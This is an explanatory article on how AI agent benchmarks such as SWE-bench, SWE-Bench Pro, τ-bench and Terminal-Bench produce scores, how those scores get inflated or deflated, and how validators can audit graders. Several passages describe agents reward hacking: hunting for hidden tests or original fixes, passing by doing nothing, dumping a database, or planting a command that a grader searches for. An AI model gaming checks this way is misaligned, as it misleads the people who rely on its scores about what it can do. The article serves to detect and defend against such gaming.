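# Judging AI assistants by task-completion benchmarks: how scores are gamed, what they leave out, and how to check them

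## What task-completion benchmarks are and what their scores are used to claim

A task-completion benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt as passed or failed. Researchers and companies use them to measure AI assistants on work that takes many steps, such as editing code, operating websites, looking things up or handling a customer's request. The main score is usually the pass rate, the percentage of tasks the assistant completed. Developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and readers tend to take a high one as evidence that the assistant is good.

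A validator here means the person or body that decides whether a benchmark score supports a claim about an assistant. This can be a release team, an outside evaluator, a buyer or a regulator, but not a scoring program. A pass rate can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Even when the ability is real, the tasks may differ from what people want done. To tell these two problems apart, a validator needs to know something about how the score is produced, so it helps to follow one task from start to finish.

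### One task, from bug report to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue and it changed the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it.

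One of the tasks, astropy-14365, comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user had reported that Astropy recognised commands in QDP files only if they were in capital letters. The line "read serr 1 2" crashed it, although the QDP program itself accepts either case. The task is this report plus the instruction to resolve it. The environment is Astropy's code from just before the human fix and the software it needs to run. The model does not receive the reference solution, which made the matching ignore case, or the nine tests that decide the result.

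Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, the report and the files that the human fix had changed. Claude 2 found the pattern that matched the capitals and rewrote it in lower case. The user's example line would then match, but files with capitals no longer would.

Claude 2's edit then went to the harness, the software that sets up each task, runs the system on it and calls the grader. The harness restored the old version of Astropy, installed it, added the hidden tests, applied the edit and ran the tests. If an edit does not apply cleanly, the harness tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too, the task scores zero. The grader marks the attempt; in SWE-bench it is a program that checks the test log for the results of two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the reported problem, and pass-to-pass tests check that older functions still work. This task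 has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests, and all nine must pass. Claude 2's edit failed the test for the bug and broke existing behaviour, so the attempt scored zero.

Claude 2 did better on another task, matplotlib-24362, in which a user wanted a plotting function to accept 0 and 1 in place of False and True. The model added the two values to a condition, and all 40 tests passed. The human fix was tidier and removed an obsolete warning, but neither affects the grade. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that an edit can pass and still have flaws. They called one success by SWE-Llama, a model they had trained, "lucky" because the edit satisfied the tests but ignored the project's own way of handling text and might not hold up against later problems.

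The last step is to average the results into a pass rate, which depends on both the model and its scaffold, the prompts, tools and control loop that make it an agent. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program picked the files it saw, and 4.8% when that part of the scaffold was changed to give it the files that the human fix had edited. Later scaffolds let a model open files, run commands and try again, and they change scores a great deal. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer had reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. One leaderboard on the SWE-bench site addresses this by running every model in the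 same plain scaffold, which its maintainers do not tune for higher scores.

### Other benchmarks, and who relies on them

SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human programmers screened for unclear reports and unfair tests, became the usual version for a time. Other well-known benchmarks keep the same parts and change what fills them:

- In WebArena, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) host copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content manager, and grade 812 tasks by the agent's answer or by the state of the site afterwards.
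- In GAIA, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) pose 466 questions that may take long searching but have one short answer, which a program compares with the correct one.
- In OSWorld, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the agent at an ordinary desktop inside a virtual machine, with 369 tasks and a custom checking script for each.
- In *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays a customer, and the agent must settle the request through conversation and tool calls while obeying a company's policy.

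*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of τ-bench, argues that the original's way of combining scores overestimates some models. An average score also leaves out the cost of running the model. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran two models on 165 GAIA questions in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $665.89, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122.49.

People use benchmark scores for different purposes. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish builders, who want to know whether an update has broken something, from users choosing between models on a leaderboard and scientists asking where the field stands. For a builder, how much a score has changed since last week matters more than how high it is. Regulators rely on evaluation too. El Filali and Bedar point out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers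 to evaluate general-purpose models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, but doesn't specify what those protocols should contain. OpenAI has used SWE-bench as one of several tests of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that benchmark results inform its decisions on deployment and safety.

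A buyer loses money when a score is too high, but a safety team has more to fear from a score that is too low, because it may then overlook a dangerous ability. OpenAI gave this reason for screening SWE-bench in 2024, saying that faulty tasks were making models look less capable than they were.

### Why a score is a proxy

Everyone in this list uses the pass rate as a proxy, a quantity they can measure and hope will rise and fall with what they care about. The buyer cares whether the software works, and the safety team cares what a model could do unsupervised.

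The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes as its starting point, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Benchmark scores are proxies that have become targets, because developers use them to choose training methods and customers use them to choose developers.

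The law covers several mechanisms, and they call for different checks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur even when nobody games the benchmark. A measured score is $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Picking the model with the highest $M$ selects for both quality and luck, so the winner's true quality tends to fall short of its score. On a leaderboard where each model attempts 500 tasks and true pass rates are around 80%, chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the true rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck is independent from model to model, the best estimate of a model's true lead over the average is its measured lead times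 $2^2/(2^2 + 1.8^2)$, or about 0.55. A model that scores four points above the average is then probably about two points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes this as the most tractable variant because Bayes' rule supplies the correction.

The correction assumes that very large errors are rare. Using the same equation, *On Goodhart's law* derives only a mild effect for normally distributed errors. If very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the highest scorers, a higher score can mean worse performance on the goal. Pass rates stop at 100%, so the result carries over only loosely. But a trick that lifts a mediocre agent by forty points is much more like one of these very large errors than like bad luck with a few tasks.

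*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In the middle of the scale, better programmers pass more SWE-bench tasks, but this can stop being true near the top. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid, some because the tests require a detail missing from the issue report. Once a model solves nearly all the valid tasks, most of the remaining points are in the invalid ones, and further gains may come from guessing or memory. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes abruptly and earlier data give little warning.

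In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the score, or on something that feeds it, and the link to the goal weakens. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher can coach general test-taking skill, which raises marks on two tests and makes each a poorer guide to the other, or can alter the marks, which raises them with no learning at all. Both kinds of distortion occur with benchmarks. A developer may train a model on thousands of problems in the SWE-bench format, which could teach it some real skill along with much that is peculiar to the format. Or the tasks and answers may themselves end up in the training data (training contamination). *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says OpenAI stopped reporting the score because it increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. Where a model does the grading, answer length is a likely cause of distortion.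 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a scoring model learns to favour length because long answers are often the informative ones, and how selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The social scientist Donald Campbell had this in mind when he warned that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. A developer whose sales depend on a leaderboard may try fifty configurations and publish the best result. The agent can also be the second party. If it was trained to make tests pass, it may search for the hidden tests or the reference solution instead of fixing the bug. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is computed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*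 set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because its models were too weak for such strategies. It is no longer safe to assume the same of agents that can browse the web and run commands.

### Five links between "it scores 80%" and "it is a good assistant"

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot observe a trait like conscientiousness directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. This definition follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. For example, the same SWE-bench result may be decent evidence of how well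 an assistant makes small repairs to Python libraries but poor evidence of how well it designs a new system.

Michael Kane, a scholar of educational testing, turned this view into a procedure called the argument-based approach to validation. Anyone who wants to use a score first lists every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. For a licensing exam, Kane's inferences go from the candidate's answers to a mark, from the mark to how the candidate would do on other versions of the exam, from there to performance on the job, and then to the decision to license.

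The chain needs one more step for an assistant, because an assistant may be able to change how it is graded, which an exam candidate can seldom do. A score of 80% is realistic. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The chain from "it scores 80%" to "it is a good assistant" has five steps.

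| Link | What has to be true | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | Good work passes and bad work fails | The tests let a half-finished fix through |
| The pass was earned | The agent did the intended work | The agent found the answer online and copied it |
| The ability extends beyond this test | The system would do about as well on fresh tasks of the same kind | The model saw these tasks in training |
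| The tasks resemble the use | The benchmark contains the sort of work the users have | The users maintain private Java code, and the tasks are bugs in public Python libraries |
| Users benefit | Completed tasks leave people better off | Checking the results takes longer than doing the work by hand |

Strong evidence for one link does nothing for the others. A perfect grader can certify work that no customer will ever request.

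The table includes two kinds of problem, gameability and narrowness. A benchmark is gameable if agents can pass without doing the work, or if the score reflects familiarity with these particular tasks. The score is then wrong even as a measure of what the benchmark is meant to test. A benchmark is narrow if its tasks are unlike the users' work, or if finishing them helps nobody. Its score may be accurate, but it doesn't establish that the assistant is good. These problems correspond fairly well to Messick's two classic threats to validity, which are a score that responds to things outside the quality of interest and a test that covers too little of that quality. Grading errors belong to neither kind, because they can lower a score as easily as raise it.

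Making a benchmark harder to game does not make it less narrow. Mialon and colleagues listed "non-gameability" among GAIA's aims, arguing that the answers do not appear in plain text on the web, that reaching them takes several varied steps, and that a reader can check the reasoning. These points concern whether an assistant earned its passes or could have produced them from memory, not how often people need an assistant to work out which astronaut in a certain group spent the least time in space, one of the sample questions. Drawing tasks from real life reduces narrowness but may leave a benchmark wide open to gaming. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bugs, so its solutions are on public websites.

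Real tasks can also be narrow. Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's types of website by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories, which is a reasonable start but samples only what a few computer scientists do online. In SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain found that nearly half the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, that 87% are bug fixes, and that annotators expected about 90% to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. They therefore limit their conclusion. A near-perfect score, they write, would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own, but much weaker evidence about software engineering as a whole. Usage data can help show how closely a benchmark's tasks match real demand.

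### What benchmark papers supply, and what they leave out

Bean and colleagues checked how often the people who made a benchmark had already argued for most of these links. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 522 by hand, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

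Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned notions with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Of the benchmarks, 61.2% dealt with a composite, an ability made up of several others. One of the review's examples is "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what the user intends and producing well-formed output. A validator cannot tell from a single pass rate which part of a composite failed.

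The benchmarks did worse in their choice of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. To choose items, 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever is easiest to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Without a defined range, it is unclear what the 500 or 2,294 tasks are a sample of. That makes it hard to tell whether ability extends beyond the test, and a margin of error like the 1.8 points above has no obvious meaning. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

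These percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general, 40.0% of which used multiple choice at least in part, so they are not failure rates for agent benchmarks. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. One expert coded most of the papers alone, and on the 46 that two people coded, agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). Any single figure could be off by a few points, but statistics and random sampling were so rare that coding errors can't explain it.

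Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for side skills such as following a strict output format.
3. Sample tasks so that they represent the whole range, and verify their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
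5. Prepare for contamination with detection tests and a held-out set of tasks.
6. Report sample size and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors, and look for failures that have nothing to do with the phenomenon.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, from the definition through the tasks to real applications.

They try the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring grade-school maths. They doubt that the score can be read as a measure of "logical reasoning", and they note that models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. A validator can also use the checklist as a set of questions to answer from a benchmark's documentation. It helps least with judging the benefit to users, because that depends on who the users are, which a benchmark's maker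 usually cannot know.

### Writing the claim down before looking at the score

In Kane's procedure, the validator writes the claim first, which keeps them from fitting its meaning to the score. Someone who has already seen "80%" can easily settle on a meaning of "good at coding" that 80% happens to satisfy.

Suppose an insurance company is considering a coding assistant for the 60 programmers who maintain its claims software. The sales material calls the assistant excellent at software engineering, a claim too vague for any test to confirm or refute. A testable version might read: *this model, in this scaffold, at no more than two dollars a task, will fix at least half of the small, clearly reported bugs in our own Python code, well enough that our maintainers accept the change after ten minutes' review, and the time saved will exceed the time lost on failed attempts.* This version names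 the system (including its scaffold and budget), the kind of work, the people, the standard of success and the comparison. The company then adds the decision that depends on the claim, such as a purchase for all 60 programmers or a trial with ten.

Next, the validator notes for each link what finding would be enough to reject the claim. For the grader, it might be more than two wrong verdicts in a hand-checked sample of 50 passes. For earned passes, it could be any sign that agents looked up the original fix, and for wider ability, a clear drop in performance on bugs reported after the model's training ended. To test resemblance, the company can sort its own last hundred bug reports and count how many look like the benchmark's. It can learn whether users benefit only by running a trial. The thresholds depend on judgement and on how much harm a mistake would do, but the validator needs to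 write them down before the results arrive.

When the claim is stated this way, a SWE-bench score could settle little of it. The score measures performance on small, clearly reported Python bugs in public code, and it doesn't measure review time. The company may decide that this is enough evidence for a trial with ten people but not for a contract covering 60.

A safety team would instead use a low score to claim, for instance, that a model *cannot* carry out a certain kind of task without human help. A low score supports such a claim only if the evaluators gave the model a strong scaffold and enough attempts, and the grader did not reject correct work. Testing GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite with only the weakest scaffold would have produced a score of 2.7%, about a tenth of its score with a better one.

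## Checking the tasks and graders for mistakes

A score means little if the grader is often wrong, so a validator checks the grader first. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the grader should pass all work that does what the instruction asks and fail everything else. Rejecting correct work pushes the score down, and accepting wrong work pushes it up. An agent can therefore get an unearned pass without trying to cheat, merely by leaving the job half done.

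When a grader fails some correct work and passes some incorrect work, the errors can cancel out in the average, so the pass rate can look about right even though many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. An audit that checks only the failures or only the passes will find just one kind of error.

### Four common flaws

The SWE-bench task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool called pyreverse for drawing diagrams of the code. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave a three-line example and asked for the diagram to show something like "a : String". The programmer's fix added a helper function named get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the bug report. A model can therefore make pyreverse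 show type hints correctly and still fail because it gave its own function a different name. Python stops with an import error while loading the test file, before running any of the tests.

The test for pylint-4551 is overly strict because it enforces one way of writing the solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this task as its main example. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues independently reached the same verdict in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the task's files without searching the web or looking up the original fix, and it marked the task as having a major flaw.

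Three other flaws are common:

- *Unstated requirements.* The tests check for something that the prompt leaves out. The task sympy-18199 describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the human fix dealt with three, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug correctly and then fail on the other two.
- *Misleading prompts.* The prompt contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so following the instructions meant failing.
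- *Low-coverage tests.* The tests skip part of the job. In a task that added a cache to a program called flipt, Dan and colleagues found that the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong. A cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Overly strict tests, unstated requirements and misleading prompts mostly cause graders to reject correct work, while low-coverage tests cause them to accept wrong work. Both problems also occur outside coding tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task in which an agent had to work out how long a route would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to the desktop benchmark, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the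 way would accept a driving route.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks like these. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the final 500 from the rest.

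By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. It examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Overly strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138, tests for functions the task didn't mention affected 18.8%, and other problems affected 5.1%.

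In whole tasks, that is 49, 26 and 7, or 82 altogether. Suppose that no model can pass those 82 fairly and that the other 418 are sound. The highest honest score is then

$$1 - \frac{82}{500} = 0.836,$$

or about 84%. The share of flawed tasks, 16.4%, is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

The ceiling is approximate, partly because a model may be able to solve some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess a name like get_annotation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of training contamination. A score below 84% therefore doesn't show that a model passed only fair tasks.

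It matters more that OpenAI audited the tasks that a good model tended to fail, which is where overly strict tests will be. Tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with such tests should be among the 362 that nobody re-examined. Zhang and colleagues report that, a year after the benchmark's release, 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), weak tests of this kind had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

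### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI reports that the two reviews agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

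The best model at the time passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. That is more than the number of sound tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. The table shows how many, based on each review's count.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
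| Broken tasks whose main flaw was low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes still unexplained | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests let incomplete work through, but too few tasks have them to explain all the passes on flawed tasks. At least 26 or 36 passes must have been on tasks whose main flaw should have made passing harder, because that many remain even if the model passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests.

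Part of the explanation is that a model can still pass some broken tasks, for example when it follows a project's usual naming habits and chooses the name the test needs. The engineers also often found several flaws in one task, so weak tests may have helped the model pass tasks that were classified under a different flaw. Other passes may have come from memory or from copying the original fix. According to The Decoder, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June for this reason. The arithmetic doesn't show how many passes each explanation accounts for, but it does show that 80.3% is not the share of tasks the model solved fairly.

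### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, worked with Reflection AI to repair the benchmark instead of retiring it. After two earlier rounds of checks and edits, Dan and colleagues audited all 731 tasks in two ways. First, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, which produced a list of 161 suspect tasks. Second, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This added 39 tasks, because some flaws show only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives a similar reason for auditing with real attempts, which is that a tolerance may look reasonable until someone submits a correct answer in a different order and it proves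 too strict.

Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours for each. They left 43 unchanged, so a flag from an AI auditor did not prove that a task was faulty. Their rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution achieves it. They never loosened a test to fit an instruction, and they usually discarded a task if the test itself was at fault.

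Each rewritten instruction was checked by blind re-implementation. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the rewrite went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because the person who edits an instruction already knows what the tests require and can easily overlook what the text still leaves out.

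A final review extended the edits to the rest of the benchmark. In total, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

| Main flaw | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or environment | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Unstated requirement | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
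| Tests too weak | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

Almost all of the 228 repairs in the top row changed only grading files, for example so that a script ran the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Some of those changes may never have altered a verdict. Without the top row, 252 tasks remain, close to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers had counted, so the 66% doesn't mean that OpenAI's 30% was far too low.

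The team also introduced a "locked protocol." While an agent works, its only network connection is to the model that runs it, so it cannot download the original fix. Afterwards, the harness copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment and grades them there, so nothing else the agent altered can affect the result.

On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. At least one system solved each task, so none is impossible. On every task, the reference solution passes and an empty answer fails. This is strong evidence that the new version seldom rejects correct work, but the evidence that it rejects wrong work is weaker. The audit covered only agents' failed attempts, and to find weak tests the team mainly compared the tests with the instructions, so the 99.4% could still include wrong patches that passed.

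### Flaws that had hidden ability

The jump from 80.3% to 99.4% also reflects newer models and the removal of the tasks that were hardest to grade, so individual tasks give better evidence of what the repairs did. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac and told agents to use the name of an application's folder as a fallback. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the test was "Sample". No system had solved the task before the engineers added a few words about removing the ".app" ending, and afterwards all five systems they compared solved it. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, no system the team tried had solved 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15. In another 44 runs, the grading program had failed because an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change.

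Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, made a cleaner comparison by running the same 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before and after repairing 28 of its 89 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards, and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had passed each of these five at most 15% of the time, but passed more than half the time once the grader recognised valid solutions.

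The repairs helped some agents more than others. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so only capable agents could benefit from fairer grading, and the two weakest agents lost ground. Grading errors can therefore understate the ability of the strongest agents the most. This may matter little to a buyer comparing products, since the ranking hardly changed. It is more serious for a safety team relying on a low score, because the 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that every system failed would have looked like a limit of the technology.

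Wrongful failures are also common outside coding. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible, for instance because a website required proof that the visitor was human. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers rated 58 verdicts on coding tasks and judged five wrong. All five were failures over details that the task had never stated.

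A search that included passes found that graders can also be much too lenient. Dong and colleagues did not examine any passes, and in *Benchmark Factory* only one person rated each task, so neither establishes that graders are mainly too harsh.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and turned the problems they found into a list of 43 checks. Some checks are for *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Others are for *outcome validity*, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The list also covers how openly the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses.

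A task's prompt should name the software versions that the agent must use. Outside services should be available, and the harness should stop the run if they fail. Each run should start without leftovers from the last, in an environment that does not change after release, and the agent should have no access to the answers. Someone should confirm that the reference answers are right, ideally with a program that solves each task. Odd results should also be investigated. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

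The checks on outcomes depend on how the benchmark grades:

| Grading method | What to check | Failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | Other correct wordings pass; listing every possible answer fails | In τ-bench, an agent could pass some tasks by printing the whole database |
| A language model as judge | Someone has measured its accuracy and consistency against people | In WebArena, the judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A" |
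| Running code | The tests cover the important cases and vary every relevant property of the input | KernelBench varied the numbers but not the shape of the data, and overstated correctness by about 31 points |
| Comparing the final state | Every acceptable result passes; unwanted side effects count; trivial changes are not enough | In τ-bench, doing nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks |

In τ-bench, some airline customers ask for things that policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should refuse. The grader checked for this by confirming that the database had not changed. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged, so it passed these tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%. In the shop half of the benchmark, only 6% of tasks had this weakness, so it would have been much harder to notice.

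When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some errors lowered agents' scores instead of raising them. In the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, and one agent's score was 28 points too low.

They also used the list to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One attack works by making a database pause and measuring the delay. The original grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even if the database never ran it. This flaw alone had inflated results by 32.5 points. A validator can often tell that a grader checks for a sign of success instead of success itself just by reading the grading rule.

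### Why one audit is not enough

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to exploit it before release. Within months, users filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 flawed tasks broke after release, when software packages, online services or web pages changed. A validator therefore needs the benchmark's version number and the date of the run as well as the score.

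Better agents uncover further flaws in a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) re-examined CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks ask an agent to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Once agents were scoring near the maximum, the researchers found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into either. Some errors were in the answer key, and others were trivial, such as the grader rejecting an unrounded number because the key had a rounded one.

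For each failure, they checked whether the agent had in fact done the task and given a defensible answer, and for each pass, whether it had followed the right process and done the right calculation. A language model screened the transcripts, and people read every failure and everything the model flagged.

When agents master a benchmark, people usually replace it with a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues argue for maintaining it instead. Their corrected version has 39 tasks, and the best agents still score between 97.4% and 100%, so it no longer ranks them by accuracy. It can still be used to compare their costs. GPT-5.3-Codex and one setting of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. When an agent fails a well-tested task, the fault is also probably the agent's rather than the benchmark's. A harder replacement starts with a new set of undiscovered flaws, as OpenAI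 found when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro.

### An audit that a validator can run

A validator seldom has 404 hours of engineers' time, but a sample is enough to estimate how often the grader is wrong.

1. *Try the grader on work of known quality.* Zhang and colleagues submit the reference solution, an empty answer and damaged versions of the reference solution, such as one with a line removed. The reference should pass and the empty answer should fail. If a damaged version passes, a person decides whether the missing part mattered. Repeating the run three times exposes graders that give different verdicts on the same work. In Terminal-Bench, re-running the reference solution was also enough to catch every task that had broken since release.
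2. *Draw two random samples,* one from the passes and one from the failures of the system under evaluation. A single mixed sample from a system that scores 90% would contain very few failures.
3. *Have two people judge each attempt separately,* from the task as the agent saw it and without knowing the grade. They mark the work as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, or the task as broken, and a third person settles disagreements. They should know the field and see the full transcript. In Dong and colleagues' study, removing the screenshots cut the number of wrongful failures that one AI judge found from 14 to 8.
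4. *Use AI auditors to find suspects, not to give verdicts.* Buchanan and colleagues compared their auditor's flags with the repairs that people finally accepted. About 57% of the flags were right, and the auditor found about 71% of the flawed tasks.
5. *Report both error rates,* with the sample sizes, how often the reviewers agreed, and the number of broken tasks.

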